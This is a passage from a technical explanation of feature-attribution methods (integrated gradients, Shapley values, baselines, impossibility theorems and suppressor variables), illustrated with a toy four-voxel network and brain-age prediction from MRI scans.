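Another objection to completeness is that requiring contributions to add up to a meaningful total has little to do with what would happen if a feature changed slightly. People often use contributions to predict this, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which also proves limits on what complete and linear methods can reveal. A baseline far from the image also makes the contributions depend on the network's behaviour far from the image.

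### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which follow the score along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x. The contribution of voxel i is

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient for the voxel along the line, and the formula multiplies it by the distance the voxel travels.

With a black baseline, the images along the line are α · (3, 1, 2, 1), dimmer copies of the original. The difference is 2α within the first pair and α within the second, so pooling keeps the first pair along the whole line and the gradient stays at (2, −2, 0, 0). Multiplying the gradient by the distances 3, 1, 2 and 1 gives contributions of (6, −2, 0, 0).

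With the grey baseline (1, 1, 1, 1), the images along the line are (1 + 2α, 1, 1 + α, 1). The differences are again 2α and α, so the gradient is the same, but the voxel values now change by 2, 0, 1 and 0. The contributions are (4, 0, 0, 0).

The contributions add up to 4 in both results because both baselines have a score of −1. With the black baseline, x2 has a negative contribution because it brightens from 0 to 1, which reduces the difference within its pair. With the grey baseline, x2 doesn't change, so it contributes nothing.

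For a real network, software replaces the integral with an average over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. They recommend checking that the contributions add up to the difference in score and using more points if they do not.

### Do the axioms lead to a straight line?

Other paths from the baseline to the image would also give complete contributions. To defend the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues first cite a theorem from economics research on how to share a project's cost among its participants. According to this theorem, only methods that add up gradients along a path satisfy all of completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity.

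Symmetry then determines the path, because voxels that play identical roles must receive equal contributions. For the function x1 · x2, if a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises x1 first, the product stays at zero until x2 begins to move, so x2 receives the whole 1, which breaks symmetry. On the straight line, the two voxels move together and each receives one half. The full proof constructs a similar function for any path on which one voxel gets ahead of another.

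The argument for uniqueness has gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues note that averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claim, and they add axioms to repair it. One of these, non-decreasing positivity, requires that no contribution be negative if the score never falls as voxels move from the baseline towards the image. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are weighted averages over paths along which no voxel's value reverses direction, at least for sufficiently smooth functions. Adding symmetry and affine scale invariance singles out the straight line among individual paths of this kind. Affine scale invariance requires that contributions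 not depend on the units or zero point of the intensity scale.

Another of their characterisations uses proportionality, which requires contributions to be proportional to voxel intensities when the score depends only on the sum of the voxels and the baseline is zero. For the score ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the image (1, 3), integrated gradients divide the score of 3 into 0.75 and 2.25, the same 1 to 3 ratio as the intensities. The Shapley value, another standard rule, divides it into 0.5 and 2.5. Proportionality rules out the Shapley split, but someone who finds that split acceptable has no obvious reason to accept proportionality.

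Integrated gradients can also be undefined. For the image (3, 1, 3, 1) and a black baseline, the two pairs in the four-voxel network are tied along the entire line from baseline to image, and the gradient is undefined at a tie. Changing the first voxel to 3.01 gives the attributions (6.02, −2, 0, 0), while changing it to 2.99 gives (0, 0, 6, −2). This difference of 0.02 in one voxel moves all the credit from one half of the image to the other, though the score barely changes.

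### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the voxels are the players. For any set S of voxels, let v(S) be the score of an image that has its actual values in S and baseline values everywhere else, minus the score of the baseline. With n voxels, the Shapley value of voxel i is

φi = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

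The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of voxels in S. This amounts to switching on the voxels one at a time in random order and taking the average change in the score when voxel i comes on.

The four-voxel network has 24 such orders. Turning on the voxels from left to right against a black baseline changes the score by 6, −2, 0 and 0. In the order x3, x4, x1, x2, the changes are 4, −2, 4 and −2. Each order divides the full change of 4 among the voxels.

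We can find the average without listing every order. Call the change produced by a set of voxels, beyond what its smaller subsets already explain, its joint effect. For example, x1 alone raises the score by 6 and x3 alone raises it by 4, but together they raise it by only 6 because pooling keeps the larger value. Their joint effect is therefore 6 − 6 − 4 = −4. All the sets that do not appear in this table have an effect of zero:

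| Voxels | Effect | Share for each voxel |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 6 |
| x3 | 4 | 4 |
| x1, x2 | −2 | −1 |
| x1, x3 | −4 | −2 |
| x3, x4 | −2 | −1 |
| x1, x3, x4 | 2 | 0.67 |

Adding up the shares gives 3.67 for x1, −1 for x2, 1.67 for x3 and −0.33 for x4. The total is again 4.

The table also shows the idea behind the uniqueness proof. A voxel outside a set does not contribute to that set's joint effect, so the dummy axiom gives it no share. Symmetry and completeness require the voxels inside the set to share the effect equally. Linearity then requires adding up each voxel's shares across all sets, so the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies all four axioms.

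Linearity is the most questionable of these requirements. In our network, x1 alone can raise the score by 6 and x3 by only 4, yet we divide their joint effect of −4 equally between them, because linearity requires us to divide each effect without considering the others.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same formula from a different set of requirements. The contributions must match the score, and features missing from the input must contribute nothing. The contributions must also be consistent, which means that if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination of the other features, that feature's contribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee call their version of the method SHAP.

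### Two "unique" answers

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Each is provably the only method that does so, but only within a restricted class. The proof for integrated gradients covers only methods that use a single path, which excludes the Shapley value because it averages over many paths. The Shapley proof covers only methods computed from v(S), which use only images in which each voxel has either its actual value or its baseline value. This excludes integrated gradients, which use the images on a straight line between the baseline and the original. In general, the two sets of images share only those two endpoints.

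For the image (3, 1, 2, 1), the methods discussed so far give these results:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | How fast does the score change with a slight change in this voxel? |
| Removal, black | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | How far does the score fall if only this voxel turns black? |
| Integrated gradients, black | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | How much does this voxel add as a black image brightens evenly into this one? |
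| Integrated gradients, grey | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | How much does it add as a grey image changes evenly into this one? |
| Shapley value, black | 3.67 | −1 | 1.67 | −0.33 | How much does it add on average if voxels appear on black in random order? |
| Shapley value, grey | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | How much does it add on average if they appear on grey in random order? |

The methods disagree most about x3. Integrated gradients give it no credit because the second pair never wins along the line. The Shapley value gives it credit because x3 would have raised the score if x1 had been absent. The methods also disagree about min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, at the image (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients credit only x1, whereas the Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call it somewhat subjective to prefer either result.

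Two maps can therefore differ even if both are calculated correctly, which may explain some of the disagreement about the ventricles that Siegel and colleagues found.

### What it means for a voxel to be absent

Using a single baseline is one of several ways to replace absent voxels when computing Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional expectation, in which v(S) is the average score over the images that match the known values in S. For convenience, many implementations assume that features are independent and fill in the missing ones from other people's data. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent, which neighbouring voxels in a brain are not.

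This difference can determine whether an unused voxel gets credit. Suppose the score is x1, and x2 equals x1 in every real scan. If we fill in missing voxels independently, x2 gets no credit. If we use the conditional expectation, x1 and x2 share the credit equally because knowing either one is enough to know the score, even though the network ignores x2. The first definition describes what the network does with its input, while the second also reflects how the voxels' values are related.

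Filling in voxels independently can produce images unlike anything in the training data. For example, a scan with a random half of its voxels taken from another person does not look like a brain, and a network's scores for such images may be a poor guide to how it processes real scans.

### Choosing a baseline for a brain scan

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. For photographs they suggest a black image, since it shows no objects. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls zero a reasonable but arbitrary baseline, and notes that some methods, including the product of gradient and input, use it implicitly.

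On the T1-weighted scans that researchers often use to study brain structure, air is black and the fluid in the ventricles is dark, so an all-black baseline represents air more than it represents missing information. Integrated gradients multiplies each voxel's average gradient by the difference between the voxel and the baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is small where an enlarged ventricle has replaced brighter tissue, so the voxels there may receive little credit even if the network relies on them to predict age. If the software has rescaled intensities so that their average is zero, a baseline of zeros is grey, and voxels of average brightness lose credit instead.

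Using a population mean as the baseline avoids the black volume, but it requires choosing whose scans to average and produces a blurred image that matches no real person's brain. The score of an average image can also differ from the average score. In the four-voxel network, the images (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) score 3 and −1, which average to 1, but their average image (1, 1, 0, 0) scores −1. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, uses many individual baselines and averages the resulting contributions, which then add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score of the baselines.

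Published studies make different choices, even for similar tasks:

- *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, on Parkinson's disease, used a black volume.
- *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* used the mean scan of cognitively normal people.
- *An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* used zeros for structural MRI and random noise for genetic data within the same model.

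The Parkinson's study used integrated gradients partly because they are complete, but then averaged the squared contributions over noisy copies of each scan. These squares are never negative and do not add up to the difference in score, so the final maps are not complete.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose a baseline made for each patient. It should have a neutral score, look like a plausible scan and stay close to the patient's own scan. They used generative models to produce a healthy version of each abnormal image, then measured how much of the attribution from integrated gradients fell outside the abnormal region that experts had marked. The results for brain MRI were:

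| Baseline | Attribution outside the marked region |
|---|---|
| Black image | 65% |
| Blurred copy of the image | 81% |
| Random noise | 82% |
| Mean of normal images | 83% |
| Generated healthy version | 60–61% |

When the map was the difference between the image and its healthy version, without integrated gradients, 89% to 90% fell outside. The generated images evidently differed from the originals in many places, and weighting these differences by the gradient removed some of the irrelevant ones.

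A lower percentage does not prove that a map describes the network better. Geiger and colleagues also show that using a perfect healthy version as the baseline would put all the attribution on the abnormal voxels, but this follows from the formula, because the image and the baseline are identical everywhere else. If the network had used a scanner artefact elsewhere in the image, and the healthy version had the same artefact, the map would not show it. Geiger and colleagues also took the maps made with a black baseline and deleted everything outside the marked region. Replacing the voxels that these restricted maps ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more slowly than expected for ideal maps. This may be because the classifier uses information outside the marked region, or because the replacements produce unrealistic images.

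Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral baseline must lie on the decision boundary, where a classifier does not favour any class. Their algorithm, which they tested on synthetic data, searches for a suitable boundary point for each image. But for a classifier with two classes, the decision boundary is a preimage, the set of all images for which the two scores are equal. This set is infinite, so neutrality alone does not determine which baseline to use. In the four-voxel network, the black and grey baselines have the same score but give different contributions.

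A network that predicts age has no decision boundary. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of climate prediction, treats this as an advantage, because different baselines can answer different scientific questions. Suppose we compare our 62-year-old patient, whose predicted age is 71, with people whose average prediction is 50. The contributions add up to 21 years and include the ordinary signs of ageing between 50 and 62. If we instead compare the patient with people whose average prediction is 62, the contributions add up to the 9 years that the clinician wants to explain. *Brain Age Prediction* takes this approach with measurements of brain regions, using the 10 most similar people in the training data as each person's baseline.

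### Millions of voxels

Integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred gradient calculations, however many voxels there are, but the exact Shapley value needs the score for every possible set of voxels. Four voxels have 16 sets, and 20 voxels have about a million. Sarpong and Commey place the practical limit at roughly 20 voxels. The brain-age network, with 4,915,200 voxels, would need 2^4,915,200 evaluations, a number with almost 1.5 million digits.

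Sampling random orders avoids the full calculation and gives the right answer on average. But even a single order requires switching on every voxel in turn, which would take almost 14 hours at a hundred evaluations a second, and a precise average would need many orders. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes faster approximations. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the scores of sampled combinations and works for any model. DeepSHAP gains speed by using a neural network's structure to combine approximate contributions from its parts, which requires further assumptions about how those parts behave.

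Researchers can also reduce the number of players by grouping voxels. Bhati and colleagues mention patches, clusters of similar voxels and anatomical regions as possible groups. Even so, only two of the 32 studies in their review used SHAP-based methods. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a brain-age model that takes measurements of atlas regions as input instead of voxels, which leaves far fewer features to compare.

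Grouping voxels into regions changes their contributions as well as the amount of computation. If we treat the two pairs in the four-voxel network as regions and use a black baseline, the first region alone raises the score by 4, the second alone by 2, and both together by 4. The regions' Shapley values are therefore 3 and 1, whereas adding up the earlier Shapley values of the voxels in each region gives 2.67 and 1.33. A region's contribution thus depends on whether we treat it as one player or as many, and on where its borders lie in the atlas.

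## Proved limits on what contribution maps can tell

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, brightening a voxel with a positive contribution does not always raise the score, and changing a voxel with a contribution of zero can still affect it.

Both errors occur in the four-voxel network. For the image (3, 1, 2, 1) and a black baseline, x3 has a positive Shapley value, although brightening it slightly has no effect on the score. Integrated gradients give x3 a value of zero, although brightening it more raises the score.

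### Opposite behaviour with the same contribution

If an image has only one voxel, completeness alone determines that voxel's contribution. Suppose the voxel has an intensity of 3 and the baseline is 0, and we want to know how the score changes between intensities of 2 and 4. Here are three possible functions, each consisting of two straight pieces that meet at 2:

| Function | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Score at 3 | Score at 4 | Contribution | Effect of brightening the voxel |
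|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Score rises |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Score falls |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | Score rises |

A and B have the same contribution, but near the image one score rises and the other falls. A and C are identical between 2 and 4, yet their contributions have opposite signs. The contribution depends only on the scores at 0 and 3, which don't determine whether the score rises or falls around 3.

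None of these functions is exotic. A, for example, is 0.5·x + 0.5·ReLU(x − 2), which a very small network can compute.

The example carries over to images with many voxels because of linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues need only a limited form of it. When the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each voxel, each voxel's contribution must be the same as if its function were the whole model. In a scan with millions of voxels, a voxel can therefore behave like A in one network and like B in another but have the same contribution in both.

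### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a map as a choice between two hypotheses about the model. For example, one hypothesis might be that the score rises when a certain voxel becomes slightly brighter, and the other that it falls. The reader sees the map but cannot run the model. The reader may use any rule to choose, including one that involves chance.

Specificity and sensitivity measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst, among all the models that fit the hypothesis.

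The theorem has three premises:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of intensities that the question is about. A black baseline usually does.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Whatever the voxel's effect within that range, the class must contain models that have this effect there and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
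- The attribution method is complete and linear.

It follows that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the map and chooses the second hypothesis with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem therefore means that no way of reading the map is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof generalises the table above. For any behaviour near the image and any number, a rich class contains a model that behaves this way and in which the voxel's contribution equals that number. Two models can therefore have the same map even though a different hypothesis is true of each. The reader cannot tell them apart from the map, so the probability p of choosing the second hypothesis is the same for both. Sensitivity is then at most p and specificity at most 1 − p.

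The result also holds for groups of voxels, and for models whose score cannot change faster than some fixed rate. It also applies to the common practice of reading a zero contribution as no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Justifying this requires distinguishing a model that ignores the criterion from one that uses it, which is the kind of choice the theorem covers.

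### How much the theorem rules out

Because specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, one suitable pair of models is enough to prove the inequality. A trained brain-age network is one member of a rich class of models, and training may have made it much better behaved than the functions in the proof. The theorem therefore shows that a map alone cannot establish how a network behaves near an image, but not that the obvious reading of the map is false for most networks.

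It also does not show that the contributions are miscalculated, because a contribution of 2 is correct for both A and B. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a related distinction. An explanation is faithful if it is grounded in the model, but it is informative only if it also narrows down how the model can behave beyond what the prediction already reveals.

Restricting the class of models can make a map informative. For example, if we know that a model is linear, we can work out its behaviour exactly from its contributions, except for how it responds to voxels that have the same value in the image and the baseline.

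The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. The gradient is 1 for function A and −1 for function B, so it distinguishes them correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough, whereas complete and linear methods can fail however small the changes are. The gradient's guarantee does not extend to larger changes.

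Bad cases can be common. One example is f(x) = a·x² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution and the contribution is averaged over baselines spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. The average of x² over these baselines is 0.75 and the average of x is 0, so the contribution is 0.25·a − 1, which is positive only if a is greater than 4. But the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive whenever a is greater than 0.5. The contribution therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. For functions and baselines of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate between a quarter and a half.

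### Tests on trained networks

This calculation depends on how we choose the functions at random, and training chooses them differently, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They used five tables of data, such as credit applications, and three collections of small pictures. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts. The convolutional networks for the three picture collections averaged 99%, 90% and 80% accuracy.

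For each of 20 test examples, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the model's output for 20 altered copies. This gave them the true answers to two questions:

- Is the output higher on average when the feature increases than when it decreases?
- Does changing the feature affect the output more than it does in 80% of comparable cases?

They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, using 40 different thresholds.

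SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. The choice of baseline made some difference, but integrated gradients often did no better than chance with either of the two baselines tested. On the tabular data, three methods based mainly on the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better: the gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies. On the images, all the methods performed close to chance.

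The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, so it cannot explain why the gradient failed on pictures. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the models for tables were simpler, so that the slope at one point was a better guide to the model's behavior further away. The experiments also treated each pixel as a separate feature and sampled only ten per picture. Attribution maps might do better at identifying whole regions, which is how clinicians usually read them, but the experiments did not test that.

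### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. To test whether a model is sensitive to a feature, one can change the feature at random several times and see whether the output changes. If the feature has no effect, the output never changes, so the test gives no false positives.

The number of attempts needed depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and we want to detect whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. According to their formula, n random attempts detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five attempts give a 92% chance of detecting it.

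The number of network evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change independently. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity of over 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations. Testing every combination of changes in a brain region with thousands of voxels is therefore infeasible. But a clinician rarely needs to know about every combination. They may want to know about one specific change, such as whether the predicted age of 71 would fall if the patient's ventricles were 10% smaller. A few runs of the network can answer that if someone can produce a realistic scan with smaller ventricles.

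### Correlated voxels and the Rashomon property

So far the network has been fixed. Another limit appears when researchers train a network again and expect the same voxels to matter. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by importance, for example by their average absolute SHAP value. They want a ranking to be:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts it higher.
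- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of contributions.)

They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if the models have what they call the Rashomon property. Models have this property if, for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second.

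The proof is that a complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and if it is also stable, it puts the same feature first for every model. But some model gives more importance to the other feature, so the ranking is not faithful for that model.

The two models are likely to be equally accurate when features are correlated, although the definition does not require it. Suppose two voxels have the same intensity in every real scan. A network that uses only the first voxel and a network that uses only the second then make identical predictions but rank the voxels in opposite ways. More generally, Caraker and colleagues show that if two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them in a model gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the models.

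Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer verifies step by step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from this property, but not that a particular type of network has it. The full project contains 305 checked theorems and lemmas. Many of its numerical results also rely on assumptions about how certain models learn, and writing the proofs in Lean exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of these assumptions.

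The theorem by Caraker and colleagues concerns whether different models agree, so it does not conflict with the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what a map reveals about one model. Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the earlier result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, because integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

### How often rankings change

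Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on a table of 30 measurements from breast tumours. Two of the measurements, a perimeter and an area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order by SHAP value differed in 48% of comparisons between models. In a separate test with 20 neural networks, 87% of all pairs of features changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. Sampling error in the SHAP values could explain part of this, but when the team recalculated the values for a single network with different random samples, only 11% of pairs were that unstable.

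Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Another two tumour measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but changed order in only 2% of comparisons, because one was clearly more important. In a loan dataset, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. The theorem also allows a stable ranking of features from different groups.

They did not test brain scans, but the conditions are common in them. Neighbouring voxels usually contain the same tissue, and aligning a scan to a template mixes their values further. It matters little to a clinician if two networks favour different neighbours, because the highlighted region stays the same.

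The two hemispheres are a more serious case. The left and right hippocampus tend to shrink together with age, so a network can get much of the same information from either one. If a convolutional network relies more on one side, reflecting its filters and later weights from left to right produces a network that relies more on the other. The two networks would be equally accurate if brains were perfectly symmetrical on average. Real brains are only roughly symmetrical, so this holds only approximately, but one network's map could still highlight the left hippocampus and another's the right for the same patient.

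The argument is weaker for single voxels. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so swapping two arbitrary voxels does not generally give another network of the same design. Whether retrained networks rank neighbouring voxels differently is therefore an empirical question.

### Averaging over retrained models

Since the three requirements conflict, researchers must give up one of them. Caraker and colleagues suggest giving up complete rankings. Their method, DASH, trains many models from different random starts and averages each feature's importance across them. Interchangeable features then have nearly equal averages, so researchers can report them as tied.

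On synthetic data, the order of correlated features changed in 16% to 19% of comparisons between single models, but in only 3% to 4% between averages of 25 models. The order of breast tumour perimeter and area changed more often, in 45% of comparisons between single models and 30% between averages of 25. It never changed between averages of 50, but this is weak evidence because the study had only 50 models in total, and each average may have contained the same ones. The study's formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models for an error rate of 5%.

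Training 25 large brain-age networks takes a lot of computation. The averages also describe what the training procedure tends to produce, but the patient's prediction of 71 came from one particular network. If that network relied on the left hippocampus, a tie between left and right describes it poorly.

This objection does not apply when the prediction itself comes from several networks. If the final score is a weighted sum of their scores, then by linearity the same weighted sum of their maps describes the model that made the prediction.

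### Ten brain-age networks compared

Levakov, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020), in *From a deep learning model back to the brain*, built a predictor of this kind from ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The full dataset contained scans of 10,176 people aged 4 to 94. On scans held back for testing, the average error was 3.72 years for the individual networks and 3.07 years for a weighted combination of all ten.

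To see which regions mattered, they computed SmoothGrad maps, aligned them to a common template and averaged them over many people. They then compared the highest-ranked voxels in different maps using the Dice coefficient, which is 0 if two regions do not overlap and 1 if they are identical:

| Comparison | Dice coefficient | Average distance between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, one person against another | 0.19 | 3.73 mm |
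| Same network, two groups of 101 | 0.74 | 1.00 mm |
| Different networks, same 100 people | 0.17 | 6.44 mm |

Averaging each network's maps over people made them much more replicable, and most of the improvement came with the first 40 to 60 people. Levakov and colleagues also combined the maps of the ten networks by taking the median at each voxel, but they did not measure whether a second set of ten networks would give a similar result.

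The last row of the table comes closest to testing the Rashomon property on brain scans. The comparison used 5% of the brain's voxels, and two random selections of that size would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.05, so the networks agreed more than chance but not by much. Noise in the individual maps cannot explain most of the disagreement, because averages over about 100 people were fairly consistent within each network. The ten networks apparently relied on partly different voxels to reach similar accuracy. The comparison does not show whether this was because different networks relied on different members of the same groups of correlated voxels.

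Agreement was better for some larger structures. All ten networks consistently used certain fluid-filled spaces around the brainstem and cerebellum, and the combined map gave the highest values to the ventricles and similar spaces. *A deep learning model for brain age prediction* compared averaged SmoothGrad maps from four networks and found similar patterns in three, with more variation in the fourth. Levakov and colleagues recommend basing general conclusions about brain regions on several models. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* also took its maps from ensembles of networks.

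Averaging maps over people does not help explain one patient's prediction. The low overlap between individual people's maps could be due to noise, but Levakov and colleagues point out that the network may also use different features in different people. If so, averaging removes some of the information the clinician wants about the 62-year-old. Analyzing that patient's scan with several networks would keep those individual features and show which parts of the map depend on the random start.

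## What the network uses and where the information lies

Researchers know exactly how a linear model behaves, because its weights show how the score responds to every voxel. Yet even these weights can point to the wrong part of the brain. In 2014, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues demonstrated this with two measurements:

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

Suppose the measurement x1 is signal plus noise, x2 is the same noise alone, and the task is to recover the signal. The best linear model has weights (1, −1), because x1 − x2 is the signal. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, the model computes 6 − 5 = 1. A model that had only x2 could do no better than guess, but someone who saw only the weights would conclude that both measurements are equally informative.

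Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. Such an input has no statistical relation to the target, but a model uses it to cancel noise in other inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose a physiological marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and make a more accurate diagnosis. A clinician who sees that the model gives sex a large weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

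Brightness can play a similar role in brain scans. If some scans are brighter overall than others, a model can use voxels that do not change with age to correct for brightness in the voxels that do. In *A lightweight generative model for interpretable subject-level prediction* (2025), Mauri, Cerri and colleagues looked for the main patterns of noise in scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The strongest appeared to be overall brightness, followed by uneven brightness left over from the scanner.

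### Generative maps and discriminative weights

Mauri and colleagues describe a scan as

t = m + x · wG + noise

Here t contains the voxel intensities, m is the average scan, and x is the variable of interest, such as a person's age minus the average age. The generative map wG gives the average change in each voxel when x increases by one. The noise includes all other differences between scans, and its covariance matrix C gives how the noise in each pair of voxels varies together.

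To predict x from a scan, the model needs a different map, the discriminative weights:

wD = C⁻¹ · wG

A voxel's weight therefore depends on the noise as well as on the effect of age. Take two voxels whose noise has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and suppose that only the first voxel changes with age. The generative map is (1, 0). The matrix C has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), both divided by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The weights are

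wD = (1/0.19, −0.9/0.19) ≈ (5.26, −4.74)

The second voxel has almost as much weight as the first, although it does not change with age. Rescaled to units of x, the prediction is the first voxel minus 0.9 times the second, each measured from its average. Its error has a variance of 0.19, compared with 1 for a prediction from the first voxel alone.

With the same noise, other generative maps give these weights:

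| Generative map | Discriminative weights |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5.26, −4.74) |
| (1, 0.9) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0.53, 0.53) |

The middle row shows the opposite problem. The second voxel changes with age almost as much as the first, but its weight is zero because it adds no information about age beyond what is in the first. A suppressor can also have the largest weight. If the effect is again (1, 0) but the noise in the first voxel has 2.5 times the standard deviation of that in the second, the second weight is 2.25 times as large as the first.

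Mauri and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they predicted age from real scans. Their generative maps showed a thinner cortex and larger ventricles, as expected with ageing, and changed little with the number of training scans. The discriminative weights varied with the number of training scans and did not closely match the known effects of ageing. These weights also differed from those of another linear model and from the SmoothGrad maps of a convolutional network.

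A generative map can mislead too, if another variable affects both the scan and the diagnosis. In a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, the patients were 77 years old on average and the healthy people 44. When Mauri and colleagues left age out of their model, its accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.4%, but the map of the "disease effect" now largely showed the effects of ageing.

### Haufe's transformation

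The 2014 paper also proposed a way to compute a generative map, or pattern, from the weights w of a linear model that has already been trained:

a = Σ · w / Var(ŷ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the voxels across the training scans, including signal and noise, and ŷ is the model's prediction. The product Σ · w is the covariance of each voxel with the prediction. The pattern is therefore the average change in each voxel when the prediction rises by one.

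In the two-voxel example with the generative map (1, 0), suppose x has a variance of 1. Then Σ has the rows (2, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). For the rescaled weights (1, −0.9), the product Σ · w is (2 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (1.19, 0). Dividing this by the variance of the prediction, which is also 1.19, gives the pattern (1, 0), in which the suppressor's value is zero.

Mauri and colleagues object that the weights affect the pattern only through the predictions. Two models that make the same predictions therefore have the same pattern, even if they use different parts of the brain. For example, if a voxel in the left hippocampus always has the same intensity as one in the right, models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) make the same predictions, and the transformation gives (1, 1) for both.

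To test this on real data, Mauri and colleagues trained two linear models on 2,600 UK Biobank scans, one restricted to a box around the ventricles and the other to one hemisphere. Each model's average error was within 6% of that of an unrestricted model. After Haufe's transformation, the two models' maps looked very similar to each other and to the generative map from Mauri and colleagues' own method. Neither map showed that its model had ignored large areas of the brain.

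The objection is correct if the goal is to find which voxels a model uses, but the transformation still helps identify what the predictions vary with. If they varied with scanner brightness instead of age, the pattern would show the voxels that vary with brightness. For an accurate brain-age model, though, the pattern is close to a map of how the brain changes with age, which researchers could compute from the scans and ages without a model.

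### How attribution methods treat suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out mathematically how much importance various methods assign to a suppressor. They used two inputs with correlated Gaussian noise, only one of which differed between the two classes, and the best possible linear classifier. The results were:

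| Suppressor receives importance | Suppressor receives none |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Haufe's pattern |
| Integrated gradients | FIRM, which measures how the average score varies with a feature across real cases |
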